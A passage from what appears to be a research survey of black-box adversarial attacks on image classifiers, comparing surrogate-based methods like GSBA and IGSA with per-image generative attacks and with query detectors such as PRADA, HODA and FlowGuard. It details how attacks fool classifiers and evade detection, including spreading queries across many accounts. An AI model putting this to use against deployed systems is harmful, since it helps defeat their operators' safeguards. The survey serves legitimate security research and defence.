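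Moraffah and colleagues acknowledge that IGSA increases the attack's running time. As x′ moves, the nearest generated image x* can change, so the attacker has to update it at every step. With 250 attack steps and a fresh latent search of 200 steps for each of nine classes, an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 would take 450,000 gradient steps through the generator. Starting each search from the previous answer would take far fewer, only 2,250 if one latent step per class were enough. Moraffah and colleagues plan to try explicit generative models, which can calculate how probable an image is. The attacker could then follow the gradient of that probability without searching for a nearest image.

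## What the reported success rates show

Moraffah and Liu tested GSBA against three CIFAR-10 classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16) and two CIFAR-100 classifiers (ResNet-50 and VGG-19). For each dataset, they used a fixed random sample of 1,000 correctly classified images as the test set. GSBA and six older methods could each send the target up to 1 million queries during training. They ran PGD on the discriminative surrogates and applied the same perturbation budget to every method.

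### Success rates with one million queries

The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks in percent, first when the attacker sees the classifier's output probabilities and then when it sees only the predicted labels. The last column shows the best result among five discriminative methods, which always came from ST-Data or DFTA (Zhang and colleagues' method).

| Target | GSBA | TDB | Best discriminative surrogate |
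|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 / 89.2 | 75.0 / 74.7 | 65.2 / 63.9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 / 88.8 | 83.5 / 80.5 | 77.5 / 70.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 / 88.9 | 80.1 / 81.2 | 75.6 / 76.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 78.2 / 76.1 | 70.4 / 73.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 99.0 / 99.2 | 74.1 / 75.1 | 59.9 / 58.2 |

GSBA's success rates are 6.3 to 24.9 percentage points higher than those of TDB, the earlier generative method from the same group. With 1,000 test images, the random choice of images shifts a rate near 90% by only about 2 points either way, so it cannot explain the difference. Randomness in training could still account for some of it, because the results don't include the spread over repeated runs. Knockoff Nets and the Jacobian method had the lowest success rates, at 18% to 37%.

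Targeted attacks were harder for every method:

| Target | GSBA | TDB | Best discriminative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.0 / 55.7 | 42.3 / 40.9 | 35.6 / 36.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 63.5 / 64.3 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 40.8 / 39.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 62.4 / 54.3 | 47.8 / 45.7 | 42.1 / 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 59.5 / 56.5 | 39.7 / 39.1 | 33.3 / 32.7 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 58.5 / 53.5 | 38.8 / 35.7 | 32.7 / 30.4 |

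Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the success rate of untargeted attacks rose for GSBA and fell slightly for TDB. The difference may be because GSBA's search has 99 possible wrong classes on CIFAR-100, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

The targeted rates on CIFAR-100 are more surprising. If Moraffah and Liu chose the target classes without regard to the photograph, a rate of 59.5% means that the generator can produce an image within δ of a given photograph for about 59 of the 99 wrong classes, on average. That would be remarkable, because GANs usually reproduce photographs badly even with no restriction on the class.

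### What each part contributes

For the ablation, Moraffah and Liu started from a base generator, trained only to produce realistic images of the requested class, and added the other parts one at a time. They also ran PGD on the auxiliary classifier. These are the success rates in percent with probability access:

| Version | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted |
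|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the auxiliary classifier | 73.9 | 50.9 | 82.7 | 44.2 |
| Base generator | 62.2 | 41.1 | 76.0 | 38.2 |
| With adversarial training images | 67.9 | 43.9 | 78.2 | 45.5 |
| With the similarity term as well | 86.4 | 53.6 | 93.1 | 54.1 |
| With the diversity term as well (GSBA) | 92.3 | 62.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 |

The similarity term made the largest difference in all four columns. This may depend on the order in which the terms were added, since Moraffah and Liu never tested the diversity term without the similarity term.

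They write that diversity helps targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. In percentage points, the gain is larger for targeted attacks in only two of the four combinations of dataset and access type. Relative to the success rate before diversity was added, it is larger in all four, though the two gains are nearly equal with labels on CIFAR-10.

The PGD row helps to separate two possible sources of GSBA's advantage. The generator may produce good training queries for a discriminative surrogate, or searching the generator may work better than attacking such a surrogate. Against VGG-16, untargeted PGD on the auxiliary classifier did slightly worse than DFTA (73.9% vs. 75.6%), so GSBA's whole advantage there comes from the search. Against ResNet-50, PGD on the auxiliary classifier reached 82.7%, higher than both DFTA (70.4%) and TDB (78.2%). GSBA beat DFTA by 29.3 points on that target, of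 which 12.3 come from a better discriminative surrogate and 17.0 from the search.

PGD is a weak baseline for transfer, since attacks that average gradients over nearby or transformed images transfer much better. Moraffah and Liu also tried FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the auxiliary classifier, and both did worse than PGD, but they did not test any attacks designed for transfer. One of those might close much of the 17-point gap without a latent search.

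### Smaller query budgets

Moraffah and Liu also plotted success against the number of training queries for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With 500,000 queries, GSBA outperformed TDB trained on the full million. With 250,000, it performed about as well as the best discriminative surrogate.

However, GSBA needs real images, which DaST and DFTA do not. For IGSA, Moraffah and colleagues used the target's own training set. An attacker with those images and their labels could train a classifier without querying the target. Neither paper reports how well an attack on such a classifier would transfer to the target, so part of the apparent reduction in queries may come from the real images.

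### IGSA with four million queries

Moraffah and colleagues gave IGSA 4 million training queries and measured changes by l2 distance. They added Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Success rates are again in percent, with probability access first and label access second:

| Target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 / 82.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 / 93.9 | 73.1 / 70.2 |
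| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 / 88.7 | 62.9 / 64.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 93.9 / 94.2 | 57.9 / 57.2 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 85.1 / 94.2 | 55.8 / 56.7 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 91.9 / 86.9 | 58.3 / 57.1 |

TDB was second here too, trailing IGSA by an average of about 12 percentage points for untargeted attacks and 20 for targeted ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, TDB's untargeted success rates were 77.6% and 75.4%.

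Neither paper compares GSBA with IGSA. On the five targets they share, GSBA has the higher untargeted success rate in nine of ten cases despite using a quarter of the queries, and IGSA has the higher targeted rate in eight of ten. IGSA may do better on targeted attacks because it can still use a generated image that is too far away for GSBA to return.

Attacks succeeded more often with labels than with probabilities in several cases, most clearly against VGG-19 (94.2% with labels, 85.1% with probabilities). The loss function may be the reason, since the squared distance used with probabilities corrects a confidently wrong surrogate more slowly than cross-entropy does. Chance in training could also contribute. The extra information in probabilities cannot be the cause, because an attacker can ignore everything except the top class. Success rates in these experiments can therefore differ by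 as much as 9 points for reasons other than how much information the target returns.

IGSA's ablation isolates the effect of each component better than GSBA's because all versions attack the same surrogate. Against ResNet-20 with probability access, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a 69.1% success rate without guidance from a generator. Guidance from a base generator raised this to 71.2%. Adding only the diversity term to the generator raised it to 75.0%, adding only the similarity term raised it to 81.5%, and adding both raised it to 89.5%.

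These figures suggest that IGSA does more than push images further past the surrogate's boundary. By the calculation in the previous section, the push depends on the weight λ and hardly at all on which generator supplies the nearby image, as long as that image is far enough away. If that push were the whole explanation, a base generator should help about as much as the full one. In the four untargeted comparisons, it provided only a tenth to three tenths of the gain, so the position of the generated images seems to matter. Measurements of how far the photographs moved would strengthen this argument.

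### Figures that appear twice

GSBA's two ablation tables give identical results for PGD, although one covers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and the other covers ResNet-20 and VGG-19. All eight PGD success rates agree to a tenth of a point, and all eight average step counts also match. The second table also lists GSBA's targeted success rates on VGG-19 as 59.5% and 56.5%. The main results give those rates for ResNet-50, and 58.5% and 53.5% for VGG-19.

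At least one set of PGD results is therefore labeled with the wrong target model. The error changes GSBA's lead over PGD only slightly. With probability access, the untargeted lead on CIFAR-10 is 18.4 points if the target was VGG-16 and 15.9 if it was ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100 it is 17.0 or 16.3 points, depending on the target. But if the CIFAR-100 figures are for VGG-19, the better discriminative surrogate accounts for 22.8 points of GSBA's lead over DFTA, more than the search does.

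All 20 of TDB's success rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also the same in the IGSA and GSBA papers, although the IGSA paper states a budget of 4 million queries and the GSBA paper states 1 million. ST-Data's ten rates with label access are identical too. Separate training runs would not agree this closely, so one paper probably reused the other's measurements. If TDB had 1 million queries, IGSA's lead over it comes partly from having four times as many. If TDB had 4 million, GSBA beat it with a quarter of the queries, so the comparison understates GSBA's advantage.

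### The missing perturbation budget

The GSBA paper's main text doesn't give the value of δ or say which distance was used, but the reused figures suggest that its experiments measured l2 distance, as IGSA's did.

The search found a close enough image of a wrong class for 76.0% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, even though the base generator is an ordinary GAN with class labels. The closest image a GAN can generate usually differs from a photograph by more than an 8/255 budget allows, so this success rate suggests a large δ.

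However, a large δ should also make PGD more successful. Moraffah and Liu report success rates of 63–77% for DFTA on CIFAR-10 with labels, far below the 99.4% that Zhang and colleagues reached at 8/255 with a quarter of the queries. This gap suggests that Moraffah and Liu used a small δ.

Several things could explain this conflict. GSBA's generator may reproduce small images unusually well, or the DFTA surrogates may have been poorly trained. The targets also differed, since Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34. More seriously, the evaluation may have omitted the check of the target's label, as the printed algorithm does, and counted every generated image within δ as a success. The paper defines success as producing an adversarial example, which implies a check, but it does not describe one.

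Code would help settle the question, but the preprint record has no link to any, and a web search finds only copies of the paper. Moraffah and Liu posted a single version, on 5 February 2024. Shi and colleagues (2025) and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) compare black-box attacks but do not include GSBA.

### The same baselines in other papers

Results for the older methods vary enormously from paper to paper. The table shows untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 with label access:

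| Measured by | Training queries | DaST | DFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moraffah and Liu | 1,000,000 | 47.1–53.3% | 62.9–76.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 250,000 | 27.0% | 99.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | 150,000 | 8.1% | 49.4% |

Shi and colleagues report success rates for DaST of 8.6% and 11.9% with the other two attacks, FGSM and BIM. DaST's success rises with the query budget, but the budget alone probably does not explain a sixfold difference. When Zhang and colleagues raised DaST's budget on MNIST from 20,000 to 10 million queries, its success with PGD and label access rose only from 27.1% to 36.1%. The papers also differ in target networks and possibly in δ.

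The baselines in the GSBA comparison were not all weak. DaST did better there than in most other tests. Sun and colleagues, who developed ST-Data, measured 19–25% for DaST on CIFAR-10 with label access, about half the rate Moraffah and Liu reported in the GSBA comparison. For ST-Data, the two papers' results agree to within 5 points on all four target architectures they share, with either kind of access. ST-Data is therefore the most dependable reference point, and GSBA's untargeted rates exceed ST-Data's by 17 to 43 points.

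DFTA is the main challenge to GSBA. If Zhang and colleagues' result held in Moraffah and Liu's setting, DFTA would beat GSBA on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the queries and no real images. GSBA would still lead on CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues report success rates for DFTA of 91.2% with labels and 94.1% with probabilities. Settling which method is better would require running both on the same targets with the same δ.

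### When a million queries pay off

One million queries is a large budget, though Moraffah and Liu present surrogate attacks as the practical choice when queries are limited. *Contract And Conquer* used an average of 291 queries per image with label access against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) needed about 300 per image for targeted attacks on the same architecture and dataset, and succeeded every time with a limit of 10,000 queries.

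At 300 queries per image, a million queries cover about 3,300 images, so an attacker with fewer images uses fewer queries by querying the target separately for each one. The 1,000 test images in one of GSBA's experiments would take about 300,000 queries.

The break-even point is higher for targeted attacks because GSBA fails on about 40% of images. The attacker would have to run GSBA on roughly 5,600 photographs to get 3,300 successes. Using more photographs would not make up for the failures if the attacker needs particular ones altered.

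Other assumptions favour GSBA. Trained with 250,000 queries, it breaks even at about 830 images, though its success rate is then only about equal to that of the best discriminative surrogate. Some per-image attacks also need more queries. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) reports averages of 715 to 836 queries for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with 94–99.9% success. At 800 queries per image, a million queries are enough to attack 1,250 images.

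These break-even points are rough. On average, *Contract And Conquer* made larger changes than an 8/255 budget allows, and a stricter limit would probably require more queries or lower its success rate. Without GSBA's δ, we can't tell which method's task was easier. The attacks also had different targets, and the 2019 attack relies on output probabilities.

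## Generative models guided by queries for each image

In GSBA, the attacker makes every query in advance and then searches the generator without contacting the target. In another family of attacks, the attacker uses a generative model to narrow the search for one image, queries the target with candidates from the narrower space, and uses the answers to choose the next candidates. The attacker in these attacks therefore knows how the target labels the final image, which GSBA does not check during its search.

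### Fitting a distribution around one image

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, looked for a probability distribution instead of a single adversarial example. The distribution covers images within the perturbation budget of x, and the attacker fits it until a typical sample fools the target. Each sample is

x′ = proj(½(tanh(z) + 1)), with z drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ.

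The tanh expression keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and proj pulls the image back into the budget. In each round the attacker draws b random vectors uᵢ, makes an image from each μ + σuᵢ, and queries the target for its class probabilities. The loss fᵢ is the log-probability of the true class minus that of the best other class, or zero if the target already misclassifies the image. After rescaling the losses to mean zero and standard deviation one, the attacker updates the mean:

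μ ← μ − (α/(bσ)) Σᵢ f̂ᵢuᵢ,

where α is a step size. Suppose two samples have u = 1 and u = −1 along some coordinate, with losses of 0.8 and 0.2. The rescaled losses are 1 and −1, the sum is 2, and μ moves down, towards the sample with the lower loss.

The update averages losses over a region, so it can succeed where the target's gradient is erratic. Li and colleagues attacked 13 defences published in 2018 and 2019, using each defence's own distance limit. They fooled six of them on every image and five more on over 90% of images. Adversarial training was the most resistant defence. On a CIFAR-10 network trained that way, the attack succeeded on 47.9% of images at an l-infinity budget of about 8/255.

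The default settings allow 600 rounds of 300 samples, or 180,000 queries for one image. By the estimate used for MAZE, a gradient computed from 300 random directions in 3,072 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.31 with the true gradient, and one computed from 20 directions has 0.08. A generative model can save queries if random steps in its latent space are more useful than random steps in pixel space.

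### A flow trained on natural images

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, kept this update but replaced the tanh expression with a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network f that turns Gaussian noise into images, and here its training data are unaltered images. The flow gives each image an explicit probability density,

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det(∂f/∂z)|, where x = f(z),

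which a GAN does not. Inverting the flow also gives the exact latent vector of any photograph, z = f⁻¹(x). The search can start there, without the reconstruction error that makes GSBA's task so hard. The attacker samples around that point, projects each image into the budget, and queries the target for probabilities.

A small latent step s changes the image by about (∂f/∂z)·s, so even when the values in s are random and independent, the resulting pixel changes depend on one another and follow the structure of the photograph. The latent vector has as many values as the image, so searching over it does not reduce the number of dimensions.

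This made the changes harder to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained three detectors to separate adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean and noisy ones, and measured their performance by the area under the ROC curve (50% for guessing, 100% for perfect separation). The two best detectors scored 98% against NATTACK and 67% against AdvFlow. They scored over 99% against a flow with random weights, so training on natural images must account for the difference. On SVHN the gap was smaller, and one detector did slightly better against AdvFlow than against NATTACK.

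AdvFlow needed fewer queries than NATTACK against adversarially trained classifiers but more against an ordinary one. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries, AdvFlow fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.4% of images and NATTACK on 100%. On images where all the tested attacks succeeded, AdvFlow averaged 949 queries and NATTACK 238. Against three adversarially trained classifiers, AdvFlow succeeded on 40–41% of images, compared with 37–39% for NATTACK, and used about half as many queries. A model of natural images contains no information about where classifiers go wrong, so the attacker still has to learn that by querying the target.

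### Learning perturbations from known networks

An attacker can get some of this information from other classifiers. In TREMBA, which Huang and Zhang (2019) introduced in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, the generative model produces perturbations instead of images. An encoder E compresses the photograph into a short vector z, and a decoder D turns z into the perturbation

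δ · tanh(D(z)).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation always stays within the l-infinity budget δ. The attacker trains both parts to produce perturbed images that fool networks whose weights they have. To attack the target, the attacker searches outward from E(x) using samples and probability queries, much as in NATTACK.

On ImageNet, Huang and Zhang trained the generator on four known networks and then tried to make four others output "tench", a kind of fish. TREMBA needed about 1,000 queries on average, while nearly all the averages for other methods were above 6,000. Its perturbations contained patterns resembling fish scales. The generator is trained to produce one wrong class and doesn't take the class as an input, so an attacker needs a separate generator for each class.

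Huang and Zhang also compared TREMBA with AutoZOOM, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images. On three MNIST classifiers, TREMBA averaged 1,064, 1,359 and 470 queries, compared with 5,874, 2,645 and 823 for AutoZOOM. Training the decoder to fool a classifier apparently helped more than shrinking the search space.

### Transferring part of the distribution

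TREMBA keeps its decoder fixed, though the target may have different weaknesses from the known networks. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, proposed CG-ATTACK, which transfers only part of what the attacker has learned. It models the distribution of successful perturbations r for a given image x, using a flow g that takes x as a second input:

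r = g(μ + σ·z₀, x), where z₀ is standard Gaussian noise.

Collecting enough adversarial examples to train the flow would be slow. The attacker instead scores random perturbations on the known networks and trains the flow to approximate

p(r | x) ∝ exp(−λ·L(r, x)),

where L is zero for a perturbation that fools the network and grows with the margin of the true class otherwise. The constant λ controls how strongly the distribution favours successful perturbations.

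Feng and colleagues assume that the weights of g are similar for different classifiers and that mainly μ and σ differ. The attacker therefore keeps the weights fixed and relearns μ and σ for each photograph from the target's probabilities, using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the spread of the samples as well as their mean.

Their tests compare all these methods on four CIFAR-10 targets, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the range across targets for untargeted attacks. SignHunter only flips the signs of blocks of pixel changes, without using a generative model or a known network.

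| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | 99.6–100% | 676–902 | 548–736 |
| AdvFlow | 97.2–100% | 841–1,079 | 562–862 |
| TREMBA | 90.9–97.9% | 82–126 | 39–66 |
| SignHunter | 93.3–100% | 135–244 | 47–119 |
| CG-ATTACK | 99.9–100% | 30–82 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the first query fooled the target for more than half of the images. For those images, CG-ATTACK is in effect a transfer attack with one query to check the result, and the relearning matters only for the rest. The known networks were trained on the same images as the target, which favours transfer. When the attack had to make the target output "airplane", the mean rose to 651–861 queries. SignHunter, which has no generative model, needed far fewer queries than NATTACK or AdvFlow, so using a generative model does not guarantee efficiency.

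Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *DifAttack++* that AdvFlow and CG-ATTACK waste some of their search because they search the whole latent representation, which can produce large pixel changes that are then clipped to fit the budget. They train autoencoders on clean images and on adversarial examples for known networks to split the representation into a part that mostly affects the label and a part that mostly affects appearance. The attacker then searches only the first part, using the target's probabilities.

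### Steering a diffusion model

The most recent of these attacks uses a public diffusion model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), published in November, use Stable Diffusion to edit the photograph under attack, whereas Shi and colleagues used it to make training images. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker encodes the photograph as a latent and runs the last five of 20 denoising steps in reverse, which gives a noisy latent.
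2. The attacker queries the target up to Q times and adjusts the latent to make a wrong class more probable.
3. The model removes one step of noise, with the original class name as the prompt, and the attacker adjusts the latent again.
4. After five denoising steps, the attacker decodes the latent into an image.

With six adjustments and Q = 120, this takes at most 720 queries per image.

Each adjustment is meant to increase log p_c(x), where c is the wrong class to which the target currently gives the highest probability. Chen and colleagues tried six ways to do this. In the most effective one, the attacker estimates the gradient from random shifts, as in MAZE, but shifts the latent instead of the image and decodes each version before querying the target. The attacker then moves each latent value up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of its estimated gradient, while staying within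 0.1 of the starting point.

The new attack lowered mean accuracy across eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%, fooling them on roughly 86% of the images they had classified correctly. APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack in the comparison, lowered accuracy to 17.7% without sending any queries. The new attack needs more than 360 queries per image to lower accuracy further than APA-GC, since with 360 it reached only 21.3%. The figure for APA-GC is an average over different surrogates, and an attacker who picked a good one would do better.

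The prompt can help too. A diffusion model predicts the noise in an image, and the prediction depends on the prompt. Write ε(c) for the prediction with class c as the prompt, ε(∅) for the one with an empty prompt, and c₀ for the original class. Runner-up guidance removes the noise

ε(∅) + w[ε(c₀) − ε(∅)] + s[ε(c) − ε(∅)],

where c is again the most probable wrong class and costs one extra query per step to find. By Bayes' rule, ε(c) − ε(∅) points approximately opposite to the direction in which class c becomes more probable according to the diffusion model. Removing noise along it therefore moves the image towards c. If the target's second choice for a dog photograph is "fox", each denoising step adds a slight pull towards foxes, while the term with weight w preserves the dog.

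With s = 2.5, mean accuracy fell further, to 6.1%. Guidance without the latent adjustments had almost no effect, leaving a ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy. Guidance also made the images less faithful. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. The FID was 57.8 for the original photographs, 59.6 for the unguided attack and 67.4 with guidance at s = 2.5. Searching instead for a small change to the prompt's numerical encoding raised the FID by at most 0.7, but spending a similar number of queries on the latent worked better with the best adjustment method.

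The attack limits each latent adjustment to 0.1 but sets no pixel-distance limit on the final image, and decoding can turn a small latent change into a large pixel change. The unguided attack's images had a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 17 grey levels per value, twice the maximum under an 8/255 budget. Much of this change probably comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, since the weakest of the six adjustment methods, which left 79.6% accuracy with 360 queries, still changed values by about 15 levels. The attack's images would fail most distance tests used elsewhere in this literature, even when a person would see nothing wrong with them.

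### Searching with labels only

Latent-HSJA, from 2022, needs only the target's labels. It runs HopSkipJump in the latent space of a GAN, starting from an image of another class and moving along the decision boundary towards the original image's latent vector. Chen and colleagues adapted it to their diffusion model and found that more queries made it less effective, with ResNet-50's accuracy rising from 37.9% after 360 queries per image to 45.2% after 7,200. The later images lay so close to the boundary that rounding to 8-bit pixel values returned many to the original class. An image that GSBA's generator places on an exact tie could fail in the same way.

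Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, published in May, address the reconstruction error as well. They encode the photograph x as z₀ with an autoencoder and search for another latent vector z, but use only the difference between the two decoded images:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀),

where G is the decoder. If z equals z₀, the result is exactly x, however poor the reconstruction. Adding the difference to the original photograph also preserves fine detail that the autoencoder loses.

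The search starts from a latent vector z_b on the target's decision boundary. The attacker queries the target with small random variations of z_b and averages their directions, counting a direction as positive if the target misclassifies the image and negative otherwise. This estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker then looks for a new boundary point on a semicircle whose diameter, of length D, runs from z₀ to z_b. A point on the arc at an angle ψ from the diameter, measured at z₀, lies at a distance D·cos ψ from z₀. Every other point on the arc is therefore closer to z₀ than z_b is, so no round can increase the latent distance from z₀. The attacker bisects the angle to locate the boundary, then repeats the process from the new point.

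The table gives the mean l2 distance for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. CGBA does the same semicircular search without an autoencoder.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Geometric Chords | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 29.0 | 15.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| CGBA | 23.0 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

For 224×224-pixel images, an 8/255 budget allows an l2 distance of at most 12.2. The new attack's mean distance is below that after 1,000 queries, though individual pixels may still change by more than 8 levels. Its advantage is largest with few queries and does not hold for every target model. Against a vision transformer, CGBA reached a distance of 1.7 after 10,000 queries, compared with 3.1 for the new attack. Targeted attacks on the ResNet-50 still had a mean distance of 12.8 after 10,000 queries.

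Khine and colleagues credit part of the improvement to a larger search space. They prove that the differences between pairs of decoded images form a set of dimension at most 2k, where k is the length of the latent vector. But in an attack on one photograph, G(z₀) is fixed and only z varies, so the set of available differences has dimension at most k, the same bound as without the subtraction. Cancelling the reconstruction error is a more convincing explanation for the improvement.

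### How these attacks compare with GSBA

After a training budget of 1 million queries, GSBA needs no queries for each image it attacks. The diffusion attack, at 720 queries per image, would reach the same total after about 1,390 images, and Latent Geometric Chords, at 2,500, would reach it after 400. CG-ATTACK's highest mean on CIFAR-10 is 82 queries per image, at which it would reach that total after more than 12,000 images. GSBA is therefore a better choice than CG-ATTACK only if the attacker has a very large number of images, the target accepts no queries during the attack, or the attacker sees only labels, which are enough to train GSBA but not to run CG-ATTACK.

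GSBA's generator learns the boundary from a copy of the target, and any errors in the copy remain when the attack begins. NATTACK, AdvFlow, the diffusion attack and Latent Geometric Chords need no second classifier for an untargeted attack. TREMBA and CG-ATTACK rely on other classifiers, but the attacker trains or downloads them without querying the target, and the attack can use the target's responses to correct its search for each image. If these classifiers match the target poorly, the attack requires more queries and sometimes fails, as TREMBA's lower success rates on CIFAR-10 suggest.

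These attacks define a small change differently. NATTACK, AdvFlow, TREMBA and CG-ATTACK keep every candidate within a stated pixel budget. Latent Geometric Chords reduces a latent distance and reports the pixel distance afterwards, while Chen and colleagues judge their images by statistical and perceptual measures. Without the value of GSBA's δ, its success rates cannot be compared directly with those of the other attacks. When a generated image is too far from the photograph, AdvFlow projects it into the budget and queries the target with the result, whereas GSBA discards it.

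## Defending a classifier against surrogate training

A defender can examine incoming queries, alter the target's answers, or train the target to be harder to fool. Moraffah and Liu tested GSBA only on undefended classifiers, and the papers that introduced the main defences did not test them against it. Claims about how each defence affects GSBA are therefore inferences from how the defence and the attack work, and the measurements all come from other attacks.

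### Distances between a client's queries

*PRADA* (2018) introduced a detector of the same name. For each new image a client sends, the detector computes the l2 distance to the nearest earlier image from that client that the target put in the same class. Distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, and the distances between an ordinary client's images should be too.

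In Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian method, each new query is a copy of an earlier image with every value moved by λ. For a 28×28 digit and λ = 0.1, the two images are at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 apart, and somewhat less where values reach the edge of the valid range. Many queries therefore lie at similar distances from their originals, which produces a spike in the distribution of distances.

Once a client has sent 100 queries, the detector computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold. On an MNIST classifier, it detected the Jacobian attack after 120 queries, only 20 queries after the attacker switched from real to altered images, and raised no false alarms.

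The threshold is harder to set for other applications. On a traffic sign classifier, the detector missed one attack at the two lower thresholds tested, because the distances between the attack's queries resembled those between ordinary images. A higher threshold caught the attack after 440 queries, but that threshold would also cause many false alarms when a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

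According to *D-ADD*, PRADA works against Jacobian attacks but not against Knockoff Nets or DFME, whose queries are unrelated photographs or generated images. GSBA's queries come from independent random latent inputs, so the attacker does not fix the distances between them either. PRADA would probably have trouble detecting GSBA unless the generator collapsed to producing near-copies of a few images.

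### How hard the images are

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' detector, HODA, uses copies of the target saved at different points in its training. An image is easy if the early copies already give it its final label, and hard if the label keeps changing until late. With five copies, hardness runs from 0 to 4. An image that the copies label dog, cat, cat, cat, cat has a hardness of 1, and one labeled frog, dog, dog, cat, cat has a hardness of 3.

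The detector makes a histogram of hardness for each client and compares it with the histogram for ordinary images. It flags the client if the correlation between the two is too low. The defender sets the threshold from ordinary images alone, so no examples of attacks are necessary. These are the detection rates for a CIFAR-10 target:

| Detector | Queries per client | Jacobian attacks | Knockoff Nets |
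|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94.2–96.7% | 1.6–4.4% |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100% | 93.8–93.9% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100% | 100% |

HODA raised false alarms for at most 0.05% of simulated ordinary clients, but those clients sent images from the target's own test set. Real clients send more varied photographs, so a deployed detector might raise more false alarms. HODA also needs 5 or 11 predictions for every query instead of one.

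HODA may work particularly well against GSBA, though Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not test it on queries from a trained generator. They found that most hard images lie at the borders between classes, and the attacker trains GSBA's generator to produce images there. As training proceeds, more of the queries should be hard, however realistic they look. They would differ less from ordinary queries on CIFAR-100, where ordinary images are harder too.

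### Many accounts, and a detector that ignores them

PRADA and HODA collect statistics on each client. If an attacker splits the queries among many accounts, each account may send too few for a reliable test. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a detector that checks each query separately. The detector is designed for systems that detect intrusions in energy networks, but the paper tests it on CIFAR-10 images.

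The defender trains a continuous normalizing flow on legitimate data. Unlike the flow in AdvFlow, it turns noise into images gradually, by moving it along a learned velocity field f. To score an incoming image x, the detector follows the field backwards to the corresponding noise z₀ and computes

log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt,

where p₀ is the density of the noise and the integral accounts for how the field stretches or compresses space along the way. If the result is below a threshold, the detector blocks the query.

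Schwarzer and colleagues compared it with PRADA and with FDINet, which uses the target's internal activations. Each test contained about 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary images, and the attack queries came either from one client or from 100:

| Detector | Attack | Detected, one client | Detected, 100 clients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | MAZE | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | DisGUIDE | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
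| FDINet | MAZE | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| FDINet | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 53.0% |
| FlowGuard | MAZE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17.0% |
| FlowGuard | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 17.0% |

PRADA's 84.0% detection rate is 168 queries out of 200, which is what it would score if it flagged every query after the first 32. Its 83.3% rate would fit the same pattern with 192 queries. So PRADA may have recognised both attacks as soon as it had enough data, which would conflict with the finding in *D-ADD* that it is insensitive to generated queries. The published version of PRADA waits for 100 queries, so Schwarzer and colleagues probably changed its settings.

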